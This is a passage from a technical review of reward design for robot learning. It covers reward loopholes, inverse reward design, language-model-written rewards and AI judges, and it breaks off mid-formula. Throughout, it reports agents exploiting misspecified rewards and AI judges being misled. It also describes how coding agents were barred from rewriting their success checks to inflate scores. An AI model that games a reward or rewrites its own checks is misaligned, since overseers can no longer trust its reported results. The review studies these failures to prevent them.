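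When a video shows odd behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest testing whether the reward encouraged it. The designer estimates the return of the observed run and of the same run with the odd behaviour removed and as little else changed as possible. If the observed run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected run scores higher, the policy has probably just not learned well enough. For the looping boat, the designer would compare the points from further laps of the lagoon with the points for leaving it and finishing the race.

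A program can also compare a new policy with one that people already trust. Pan and colleagues measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. They tested three versions of this measure on five sets of 10 to 23 policies, which one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic, and calculated how often each version gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and every version fell below 60% on at least one set. The task is difficult partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

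Testing under changed conditions is the best way to expose a policy that depends on a simulator's mistakes. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines simulators that are neural networks trained to predict how the ANYmal D quadruped moves. The researchers trained policies inside these simulators and then ran them in a separate, hand-built physics model, where the policies from every simulator they had trained from scratch fell or stood still. The researchers could not tell from how accurately a simulator predicted motion whether its policies would walk.

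Before trusting the second simulator, they checked that a policy already known to walk also walked in it. This policy had two feet on the ground 79% of the time, compared with 84% in a recording, and its speed errors were 0.069 and 0.072 metres per second. Without a check like this, a failure in the second simulator could be caused by the simulator itself.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that simulators can also make good policies look bad. They tested more than ten robot-control models on five benchmarks. Often, a model put an object in the right place and the simulator then threw it out at several metres per second. This happened because the simulator had let two objects overlap slightly and then separated them in a single step. The benchmarks' own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. A designer who looked only at the success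 rate might have rewritten a good reward. Zhou and colleagues' software flags objects that start moving faster than the contact could have caused, replays the run exactly, and repeats it with one simulator setting changed.

A second simulator can't detect a fault that both simulators share, and it is little help when the reward itself is wrong. For example, the arm that flipped its brick used an ordinary movement that would work in any accurate simulator and on a real table.

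## Inferring the intended reward from the one that was written

A designer who tests a reward in a few environments knows only that it works there, but a robot that takes the reward literally will also follow it in environments the designer never tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one, valid only for the environments the designer had in mind. The robot infers which rewards the designer could have meant and acts cautiously where those rewards differ.

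### From the written reward to the intended one

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let W be the written reward and T a candidate for the intended one. V(W, T) is the return, measured by T, of the behaviour that W produces in training. The probability that a designer who wants T would write W is

P(W | T) = exp(β V(W, T)) / Z(T)

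The number β sets how reliable the designer is. At zero the designer writes rewards at random, and at high values mistakes are rare. Z(T) is the sum of exp(β V) over every reward the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(T | W) ∝ P(W | T) × P(T)

P(T) is the prior, meaning how plausible T was before the designer wrote anything. The result is called the posterior.

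Suppose a robot can cross a garden by a path of ten dirt cells or a shortcut over six grass cells. The designer writes a reward of −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell, so the robot takes the path. Assume the designer could have written only one other reward, −1 for both, which would send the robot over the grass. With β at 0.5, a designer who minds grass values the path at −10 and the shortcut at −18, and so writes the first reward with a probability of 98%. A designer who doesn't mind grass values the shortcut at −6, and would write the first reward only 12% of the time. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the designer minds grass is now 89%.

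### A robot that meets lava

The garden had no lava, so the designer never thought about it, and the written reward gives it a weight of 0. Three candidates for the intended reward might agree about dirt and grass but give each lava cell +20, 0 or −20. No route in the garden touches lava, so any given route has the same return under all three. The candidates therefore explain the designer's choice equally well, and each keeps its prior probability of one third.

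Now the robot has to cross new terrain. The direct route has four dirt cells and two lava cells, and the detour has ten dirt cells.

| Weight of a lava cell | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 36 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| −20 | −44 | −10 |
| **Average** | −4 | −10 |
| **Worst case** | −44 | −10 |

A robot that follows the written reward literally drives into the lava. So does one that maximises the average over the candidates, because love and hatred of lava cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the route with the best worst case:

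route = argmax over routes of ( min over plausible T of T(route) )

This sends the robot round.

The worst case depends on where each candidate reward has its zero. Adding 50 to every route's return under the −20 candidate doesn't change which route that candidate favours, but it changes the worst cases to −4 for the direct route and −10 for the way round, so the cautious planner drives through the lava. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and got the best results by setting the reward for the robot's typical behaviour in training to zero under every candidate.

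In the gridworld experiments, the training maps had no lava, but 5% of the cells on the test maps were lava. When the robot had a separate yes-or-no input for each type of terrain, the cautious planner reliably avoided the lava. It also coped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors had always given matching readings in training, but on the test map some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot went to the target that registered on both sensors.

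### What caution costs

If the unfamiliar red cells are brick paving, which is as good as dirt, the direct route earns a reward of −6 and the cautious robot gets 4 less by going round. If they are lava, going round earns 34 more than crossing them. Caution therefore earns more reward on average only if more than about one unfamiliar surface in ten is as bad as lava. The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. They expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will be important.

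The range of candidate weights determines how long a detour the robot will take to avoid something. With −20 as the lowest weight for lava, it accepts any detour shorter than 44 dirt cells and drives through the lava if the detour would be longer. The designer has to choose this lowest weight without having thought about lava.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested a related method on a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled robot, in a 3-D simulator. They inferred the reward from a person's driving instead of from a written formula. The person drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass and no mud, but the test area had mud. A standard method for learning from demonstrations left the weight of mud at zero, which made mud more attractive than grass.

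| Test route | Time in mud, standard | Time in mud, cautious | Path length, standard | Path length, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

Avoiding mud made the second route 63% longer but barely lengthened the other two. Caution explains less of this result than it seems to, because the method gives a terrain the lowest possible weight only if uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold, and mud fell just short. The robot instead used mud's average weight, which was negative probably because the allowed weights ran from −2 to 1. With a lower threshold, the method would have given grass and mud the same lowest weight.

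A newer version of the cautious step doesn't need a list of terrains. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the written and intended rewards have a correlation of r over the behaviour of a trusted policy. They train against the worst reward that fits this assumption, which comes down to maximising

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

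Here m is the new policy's average written reward, scaled so that the trusted policy's reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state-action pair, differs from the trusted policy's. With r = 0.6, a policy with m = 2 and χ² = 13 scores −1.2, while one with m = 1 and χ² = 1.25 scores 0.2 and is preferred.

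A positive score guarantees an improvement on the trusted policy if r is right and the new policy only does things the trusted one sometimes does. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method got better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for deviating from a trusted policy. The designer still has to guess r, because measuring it requires knowing the intended reward.

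### One reward per environment

The same inference can make rewards easier to write. Suppose the designer of the garden robot has a second garden, where the path is 20 dirt cells long and the grass shortcut is still six. The robot should take the path in the first garden and the shortcut in the second. The designer sets the reward for each dirt cell to −1 in both gardens, and the reward for each grass cell to −9 in the first and −1 in the second. Each grass reward would make the robot take the wrong route in the other garden, and their average, −5, would make it take the wrong route in the second.

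But the behaviour in the first garden implies that a grass cell costs more than 1.7 dirt cells, and the behaviour in the second implies that it costs less than 3.3. A weight of −2.5 works in both. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* finds such weights by multiplying the likelihoods from N environments:

P(T | W₁, …, W_N) ∝ P(W₁ | T) × … × P(W_N | T) × P(T)

The robot then plans with the average of the posterior, so this version makes no use of caution.

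The researchers tested it with 30 people on gridworlds and 60 people on a simulated seven-joint arm, recruited from an online labour platform. Participants saw the desired path and adjusted weights with sliders until the robot followed it, either in one environment at a time or in all of them together. Working on one environment at a time took 51% less time on average and cut regret in new environments by 70%. Regret is the intended reward that the robot loses by not behaving perfectly. On the gridworlds, the average rating for ease of use was 5.49 for one environment at a time and 2.35 for all of them together.

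In further gridworld studies, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five in every environment, the designer still has to balance all of them each time, and with only two the trade-off is trivial. The saving in time was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Participants always knew exactly which path they wanted, whereas a designer often finds that out while watching the robot.

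### Choosing the next environment to test

Designers usually discover a faulty reward when the robot happens to reach an environment where the reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for such environments during development. After each revision, the program updates its posterior over the intended reward and proposes the environment that should reduce its uncertainty most. The designer then revises the reward to work there too.

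In the garden example, the penalty for a grass cell is between 1.7 and 3.3 times the penalty for a dirt cell. A third garden with a 15-cell path and a six-cell shortcut would split that range in half, because the two routes are equal at 2.5. A garden with a 60-cell path wouldn't narrow the range, because every value in it favours the shortcut. The current reward has a good chance of being wrong where plausible rewards favour different behaviour, so the program can find failures without searching for them directly.

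He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task, in which a car merges into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, the environments the program proposed improved the reward faster than random environments or those with the most crowded traffic. They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their institution, who revised rewards over four rounds. In new environments, the rewards revised using the program's proposals led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road.

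Some of the most useful environments the program proposed looked easy. On one nearly empty road with two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. In other environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which would not show up in a count of violations. However, the program can propose only environments that its simulator can generate. Here the environments varied only in where the cars and cones started, so none could show how the car would behave on ice.

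### Correcting a reward by marking bad behaviour

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that lets the designer correct the reward without editing its formula. Training pauses at regular intervals so the designer can watch the ten rollouts that score best under the current reward. The designer marks any bad stretch and explains the problem by picking a feature, a sequence of actions or a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".

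The program makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping the part named in the explanation and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the designer would mark a given stretch, and the program subtracts a multiple of that prediction from the reward. The penalty therefore grows for behaviour that the designer keeps marking.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the user marked | Average marks |
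|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Turning costs nothing | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Highway driving | Changing lanes costs nothing | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123 |
| Ordering stock | Deliveries cost nothing | More than five orders in a week | 4 |

In the gridworld, the written reward subtracted 1 for each step forward and gave only 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent turned on the spot forever. In all three tasks, agents trained with ITERS eventually performed as well as an agent trained on the intended reward. But the users were programs that marked every fault by a fixed rule, and a person might not be patient enough to make 123 marks.

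ITERS spares the designer from writing the missing term, but the designer still has to set the size of the penalty, which Gajcin and colleagues did by trial and error. On the highway, a multiplier of 2 worked, while 0.5 and 1 failed to reduce lane changes within 50 rounds. In the gridworld, 0.1 worked best and 0.2 slowed learning, possibly because it penalised good actions too.

### When the inference goes wrong

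Inverse reward design can be uncertain about lava only if lava looks different from dirt and grass in the robot's inputs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by replacing the terrain labels with 50 raw numbers per cell. The robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. It did worse when the designer's reward used labels from a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The inference then had to find weights on the raw numbers that would reproduce behaviour based on the labels, and also estimate how uncertain those weights were. A walking robot whose reward has no input for noise can't infer that its owner wants quiet footsteps. In He and Dragan's method, the designer can add a feature later, but the program then has to reinterpret every earlier reward.

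The inference also relies on the written reward working in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that written rewards often don't. In Booth and colleagues' study, for example, one participant's reward made drinking forever the best policy. Inverse reward design would treat that reward as strong evidence that the participant wanted the agent to drink forever. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) adds that designers may have false beliefs about the robot, and so write a reward that would work only on the robot they imagine. A designer can reduce both risks by watching the trained behaviour before running the inference.

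Computing time is a bigger obstacle for legged robots. Evaluating a candidate reward requires finding the behaviour it produces, which means solving a planning problem. For each proposal, He and Dragan compared 500 candidate rewards in 64 environments, or 32,000 planning problems. This took only four minutes because their driving task is simple enough to solve hundreds of problems at once. If each problem needed a 15-minute training run, a single proposal would take about 11 months of computing time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations that need fewer solutions, but they also describe planning as the bottleneck.

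### Few tests on real robots

The main experiments on all four methods used small simulated tasks, and there is little evidence from physical robots. In the closest recent work, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a written reward and learned a correction from comparisons between rollouts. They tested this in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. Their method matched or beat every alternative they tried, although longer training on the corrected insulin reward eventually made the results worse.

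Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, applied a similar approach to a physical Franka arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up a block and move it to a goal, but the written reward covered only the distance from hand to block. With a learned correction, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts after 800,000 simulated training steps, while a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons never succeeded. On two easier tasks, the final gap between the methods was only five percentage points. A program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons for the physical tests, so these tests don't show how well the correction would work with a person's judgements.

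## Having a language model write and revise the reward

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that a person has written. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write the reward, usually as a short program, and revise it after each round of training. Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator code that defines what a reward can measure, such as joint angles or the position of an object.
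2. It writes several reward programs.
3. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each one.
4. The system scores the policies, picks the best reward and reports to the model how training went.
5. The model writes a new batch based on that reward.

Having a language model write and revise the reward automates the designer's trial and error. Unlike Claude in the quadruped experiments, the model writes the reward terms as well as adjusting their weights. The systems differ mainly in how they score a policy, how much information the model gets about earlier attempts, and how they divide training time.

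### Eureka

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Each task had five searches of five rounds, with 16 rewards per round, so a single task could involve 400 training runs.

The Eureka paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%. The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, since the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. But each expert reward was a single published formula, while Eureka could try hundreds, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat an expert who had the same number of training runs.

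One of their examples shows what a revision looks like. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4's first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revision replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which rewards closeness. It also added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5:

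penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

This penalty is 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so spinning faster reduces the penalty. A person reading the code would probably have questioned that term. Eureka selects rewards only by the trained policies' scores on the task metric, so an odd term can remain if the policy performs well.

After each round, GPT-4 received the value of every reward term at several points in training, along with the task metric. When Ma and colleagues gave it only the task metric, the average score on the first set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 rewards also gave better results than one round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first drafts.

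Eureka needs a task metric that a program can compute, and such a metric can miss what people want. Ma and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4 comments written by a person who had watched a simulated humanoid run. When 20 people watched videos of the resulting policy and the original, a large majority preferred the new one, although it ran slightly slower.

### Human judges, training budgets and tree search

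Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, argue that anyone who can write a good task metric could probably write a good reward too. Instead of using a metric, they had people watch pairs of videos and choose the better one. They then turned these choices into a score for each reward using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players.

REvolve also keeps a population of rewards in 13 groups, whereas Eureka revises only the best reward from the last round. To make a new reward, GPT-4 either changes one term of an existing reward or combines the best terms of two.

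On a simulated humanoid, a separate group of people compared the final policies. REvolve received an Elo rating of 1586, Eureka 1557 and the expert-written reward 1407. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer REvolve to Eureka about 54% of the time and to the expert reward about 74% of the time. This version of Eureka also used human judgements. With automatic scores instead, REvolve dropped to 1514 and Eureka to 1434, so on this task the human feedback mattered more than the population. In a driving simulator, the population mattered more. Hazra and colleagues used only two random starts, so small gaps like the one between REvolve and Eureka may be due to chance.

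Human judgement takes time. Ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos in every round. If each video lasts 35 seconds and people watch them one after the other, they spend about four hours watching per round between them, or 27 hours over the seven rounds.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ORSO*, try to reduce the training time. Suppose a designer has 16 rewards and a full training run takes an hour. Training all of them takes 16 hours. Training each for 15 minutes and then finishing only the best four takes seven hours, but this could discard a reward whose policy improves slowly at first and would have ended up the best. ORSO instead repeatedly chooses which policy to train a little further, so it can return to one it had set aside.

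With the same amount of simulated experience, ORSO's policies did 56% better on average than those from methods like Eureka, which give every candidate reward the same amount of training. Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much training ORSO wastes. The proof assumes the best reward is ahead of the others at every stage, so it doesn't cover a good reward that starts behind.

RF-Agent (2025) arranges its rewards in a tree, where each branch is a revision of an earlier reward. According to Sadikoglu and colleagues, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search balances revising branches that have scored well against trying branches it has seldom explored. It can return to an older reward when recent revisions bring no improvement, which Eureka can't do within a search.

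### Completing the task and following the instruction

Lee and colleagues built Reward Design Agent (RDA) because policies trained on generated rewards often completed a task in ways the instruction ruled out. OpenAI's GPT-5 first splits the instruction into about five to ten subtasks and writes rewards with terms for each. After training, GPT-5 looks at video frames from three rollouts per policy and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with an explanation. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewrites one subtask if necessary and changes the reward to fix the main fault.

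Lee and colleagues compared RDA with their own version of Eureka, which also used GPT-5 and had the same training budget. They measured success with the simulator's built-in check. To measure alignment, or how well the behaviour followed the instruction, they had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rate videos. Each task had three random starts.

| Humanoid task | Success, RDA | Success, Eureka | Alignment, RDA | Alignment, Eureka |
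|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Deliver a package | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Go through a door | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Basketball | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The package task is the clearest case of success without alignment. Eureka's policy delivered the package in 95% of attempts, but it threw the package instead of pushing it.

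The basketball result is much less convincing. RDA's policy never scored a basket, yet GPT-4.1 gave it full marks for alignment. Full marks were supposed to mean that the robot had achieved every goal, so that score is almost certainly wrong. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. Without this task, the average alignment is 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka, so the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

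The human-written rewards did far worse on these four tasks. Lee and colleagues give their average scores as 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success in the text, but as 0.16 and 0.05 in a chart. The chart is probably correct, because its figures match the averages of the individual task results. The alignment scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues describe dividing a rating from 1 to 5 by 5, which can't give less than 0.2, yet some of their scores are 0.

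On twelve shorter tasks with a robot arm, the two methods were much closer. RDA averaged 0.90 for success and 0.95 for alignment, while Eureka averaged 0.87 for both. Only RDA succeeded at plugging a charger into a socket, but Eureka did better at stacking cubes and inserting a peg.

### Making the robot use both hands

The package task shows how RDA uses a fault seen on video to revise the reward code. GPT-5 split the task into seven subtasks, the third of which was to place both hands on the back of the box. In an early round, the policy leaned its torso on the box instead. GPT-5 scored this subtask 0.5 and wrote that the hand-contact term was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. It attributed the fault to the rewards for moving the box forward, which it judged to outweigh the reward for using the hands.

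It then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms, and made two changes to the reward. It raised the weight on hand contact relative to forward speed, and it multiplied the rewards for forward motion and progress by a new number:

two-hand contact = min(left-hand score, right-hand score)

Taking the minimum stops one hand from making up for the other, as it could with an average. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the minimum is 0.1, so a robot pushing with one hand would get only a tenth of the reward for moving the box. Multiplying the movement reward by this score also works better than adding the score as a separate term, because the robot can't compensate for poor contact by pushing faster.

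Over the following rounds, alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.68 while the policy continued to deliver the package. The revised code still has a loophole, because it measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's back face, not whether the hand touches the box. A hand hovering 10 centimetres behind that point scores about 0.6, so a robot could still earn reward by pushing with its torso and holding its hands nearby.

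In the charger task, one reward for bringing the plug to the socket used exp(−200 × distance), with distance in metres. At 5 centimetres this is 0.00005, so the robot gained almost nothing by moving closer. GPT-5 changed the 200 to 20, which gives 0.37 at the same distance. It also added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre, because the robot tended to hover in front of the socket instead of pushing the plug in.

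### How much the videos and extra candidates help

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of RDA on the package and charger tasks, starting from Eureka and adding one part at a time.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Continuing from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Adding video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adding subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Video analysis accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment. The benefit of subtasks is less certain, because in the main results RDA succeeded on the charger task only 67% of the time. That would make its average over the two tasks 0.84, about the same as without subtasks. The difference may come from the number of candidates, since the main experiments used four per round on the arm tasks and this test may have used eight.

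The number of candidates had a large effect:

| Rewards per round | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

When RDA was limited to one reward per round, it succeeded only a fifth of the time, even with the same video analysis and subtasks. The search therefore needs more than one attempt per round, because even after a good diagnosis of the last failure, the model's next reward often fails for some other reason.

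### ROOT's record of experiments

RDA and Eureka both build on the most recent winning reward. ROOT, an automated search by Sadikoglu and colleagues, keeps every experiment, including the failed ones, in an "experience tree". Each entry holds the reward code, the trained policy, the planned change and its expected effect, the measurements, a description of the video and a short lesson.

Three copies of a language model, each with a different role, plan the next experiment. The first proposes which earlier reward to revise and how. The second has to find at least one flaw in the proposal and one past experiment that it overlooked. The third resolves the disagreement and writes precise instructions for the new reward. If two or more revisions of the same reward have brought no improvement, the first model has to start from a different reward or change the reward's structure. The same rule could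 help a person tuning a reward by hand.

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on seven tasks. For the gaits, the score measures how well the robot's footfalls match the requested pattern, and for some gaits it also includes speed and smoothness. For hopping and running, the score is average speed multiplied by the share of the trial that the robot survived.

| Task | ROOT | Best other method |
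|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, trot | **86.8%** | 79.6% (Eureka) |
| Quadruped, pace | **78.4%** | 77.5% (Text2Reward) |
| Quadruped, canter | 70.5% | **70.8%** (LAPP) |
| Ant, sideways crab crawl | 47.7% | **65.2%** (Text2Reward) |
| Ant, spider creep | 35.5% | **54.4%** (LAPP) |
| Hopper, hopping | **1.82** | 1.71 (CARD) |
| HalfCheetah, running | 6.99 | **7.08** (Text2Reward) |

ROOT came first on three tasks and second on the other four. No other method was as consistent. Text2Reward, for example, led on the crab crawl but reached only 15.9% on the spider creep. The differences on pace, canter and running are small, and Sadikoglu and colleagues measured variation only between runs of the final policy, so repeating the whole search could change the order.

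They also showed people pairs of videos of the canter and the two Ant gaits, and asked which better matched the requested behaviour. People preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, not counting ties. The low end is close to chance, and the comparisons pooled all the other methods, including some that had failed at the task. Still, people leaned towards ROOT on the two Ant gaits, even though its footfall scores there were well below the best. People may have been responding to posture, which the footfall score doesn't measure.

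As with RDA, much of the benefit came from information about earlier attempts. On these three gaits, accuracy fell to 11% without the history, as mentioned earlier, and to 2% when the video feedback was also removed. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test ROOT with its history but without video, so the value of video in the full system is unknown.

The trotting policy also ran on a real Unitree Go2, without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, it stepped more regularly than both the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. The manufacturer's controller was better at moving diagonal legs at exactly the same time.

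### Success checks on real robots

All of these searches took place in simulation, where a program can read the exact position of every object. On a real robot, somebody has to work out from cameras and sensors whether an attempt succeeded, and then reset the scene. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs for both jobs and then improve the robots' policies. Each of their eight stations had two robot arms and its own agent.

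In the first stage, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and fast the success check must be. The agent then writes a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. To check whether a robot has fastened a zip tie, for example, the program finds the strap and the head in images from two cameras. It counts a success only if the strap passes through the head in both views, because one view can be misleading. For putting a pin in a hole, the program combines the camera image with the depth of the gripper and the force on it.

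In the second stage, the agents could change the training code but not the success check, so they couldn't raise their scores by rewriting the check. They tried reinforcement learning, hand-written control rules and imitating demonstrations, and they copied successful ideas from each other. The reward stayed sparse, so the design work went into the check and the learning method rather than a long list of reward terms.

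Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. The project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* labels this figure "pass@8", which means that the robot had up to eight tries and needed to succeed once. If the tries were independent and each had a probability p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99

and p is only about 44%. The tries were not independent, because the robot continued from its last failure and could correct it, so 44% is not an estimate of its success on the first try. It does show how different the two measures can be. For a job where the robot can simply try again, eight tries may be a fair test. For one where a failure breaks the part, the success rate on the first try matters much more.

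The agents also had more trouble with real robots than with simulated ones. When the task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target using hand-written control rules, all three agents that Xiao and colleagues tested succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Friction and small differences between machines made it harder to tell whether a change had helped. The scores also seem to have been noisy. A timeline on NVIDIA's project page lists a gain of 10.8 percentage points from the best idea for inserting pins, but also a gain of 12.5 points labelled "Re-evaluate", apparently from testing again.

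Going from one robot station to eight cut the search time for the pin-insertion task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But the agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, so each robot was idle for longer and language model use grew faster than the number of robots.

### When another AI model is the judge

These systems write the reward formulas for the designer, but a person or another AI model still has to evaluate which policy is good. Newer systems often use an AI model for this.

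| System | Model that writes the code | What scores the policies during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4 | A fixed task metric |
| REvolve | GPT-4 Turbo | People |
| ORSO | GPT-4 | A fixed task metric |
| RDA | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| ROOT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with simulator measurements |
| ENPIRE | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6 | Success checks written by the agents |

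Vision-language models can make large mistakes when they judge movement. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three such models rate the final policies from 1 to 5. For the trot, the models gave LAPP's policy 3.94, although its measured accuracy was 0%. They gave 4.61 to the policy from another method, Language to Rewards, which had an accuracy of 9.8%, and 4.67 to ROOT's, which had an accuracy of 86.8%. The accuracy score is strict because it multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a failure on any one brings it close to zero. But a designer who saw only the ratings would have thought that the Language to Rewards policy was almost as good as ROOT's.

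A search makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one bad policy in ten. If a search produces 40 bad policies, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. The search then picks that policy because of its high score. Lee and colleagues and Sadikoglu and colleagues used a different model for the final evaluation, but this helps only if the two models don't make the same mistakes.

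The judge may also depend on the reward it is supposed to check. RDA shows GPT-5 the reward code and the value of each term alongside the images, and tells it to use both. This helps with details that are hard to see. But if a term called "hand contact" measures only how close the hands are, a high value could lead the model to conclude wrongly that the robot is touching the box. ROOT guards against a different error by giving its final judges facts from the simulator, such as whether the robot fell, and telling them not to contradict these.

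Sometimes measurements are more useful than descriptions of images. On a simplified T-block task, Xiao and colleagues compared three versions of the same coding agent. The version that could process images directly first succeeded after 55 minutes, the one without images after 72, and the one that had to query a separate vision model about the images after 99.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these experiments, so the same methods would probably do better today. The improvement may be smaller on easy tasks, since Eureka still matched or beat the expert rewards on most of its simpler tasks with the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4. Better judges might help more than better reward writers, because RDA's largest gain came from analysing videos. But a newer model would still need to be tested on rollouts that people have already labelled, to check that it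 can tell a trot from a convincing imitation of one.

### Many training runs for one policy

A language model can write a reward in seconds, but testing it takes a whole training run. A search with RDA trains 40 policies for a humanoid task and takes 240 to 360 hours on A100 data-centre graphics cards. The shorter arm tasks take 20 to 40 hours. REvolve's humanoid search used much more computing time, at 24 hours per round on 16 of these cards, or about 2,700 card-hours over seven rounds. More training time doesn't guarantee better behaviour, though. In Sadikoglu and colleagues' comparison on two gaits, ROOT used less training time than Eureka and produced policies that got higher ratings.

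Lee and colleagues suggest having the language model look for faults in its rewards before any training. Some of the checks described earlier would fit here, such as calculating the reward for crashing or staying still. They take almost no computing time and could have caught the fault in Eureka's first draft, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object.

The search trains many policies but is designed to return only one. RDA keeps the best reward from each round and revises it, so later candidates tend to be variations on the same idea. REvolve keeps its groups of rewards partly separate to preserve variety in the reward code, but two very different formulas can train the same gait. ROOT saves every policy it trains, then returns the one that best matches the description. A designer could look through the rest for an alternative style, but many are failed attempts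 at the same behaviour. Methods designed to produce variety, by contrast, require each policy to do the task well and to differ from the others.

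## Computing a small set of different policies that all do the task

A designer who can't write down everything they want can usually write down part of it. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues, 2020) proposes computing a few policies that all do nearly as well as possible on the written part but behave differently, so that a person can pick one. For example, a household robot's reward might cover reaching its charger without hitting the furniture, while its owner would also like it to stay out of the nursery. If one of the policies avoids the nursery, the owner can choose it without writing a rule about nurseries.

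### Scoring a whole set of policies

Ghasemi and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure ρ, the share of time it spends in each pair of state and action. This is enough to calculate its average reward, since each pair contributes its reward multiplied by its share of the time. It also gives a way to compare two policies. If m is the average of their occupancy measures, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is

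JSD(ρ₁, ρ₂) = ½ Σ ρ₁ log₂(ρ₁/m) + ½ Σ ρ₂ log₂(ρ₂/m)

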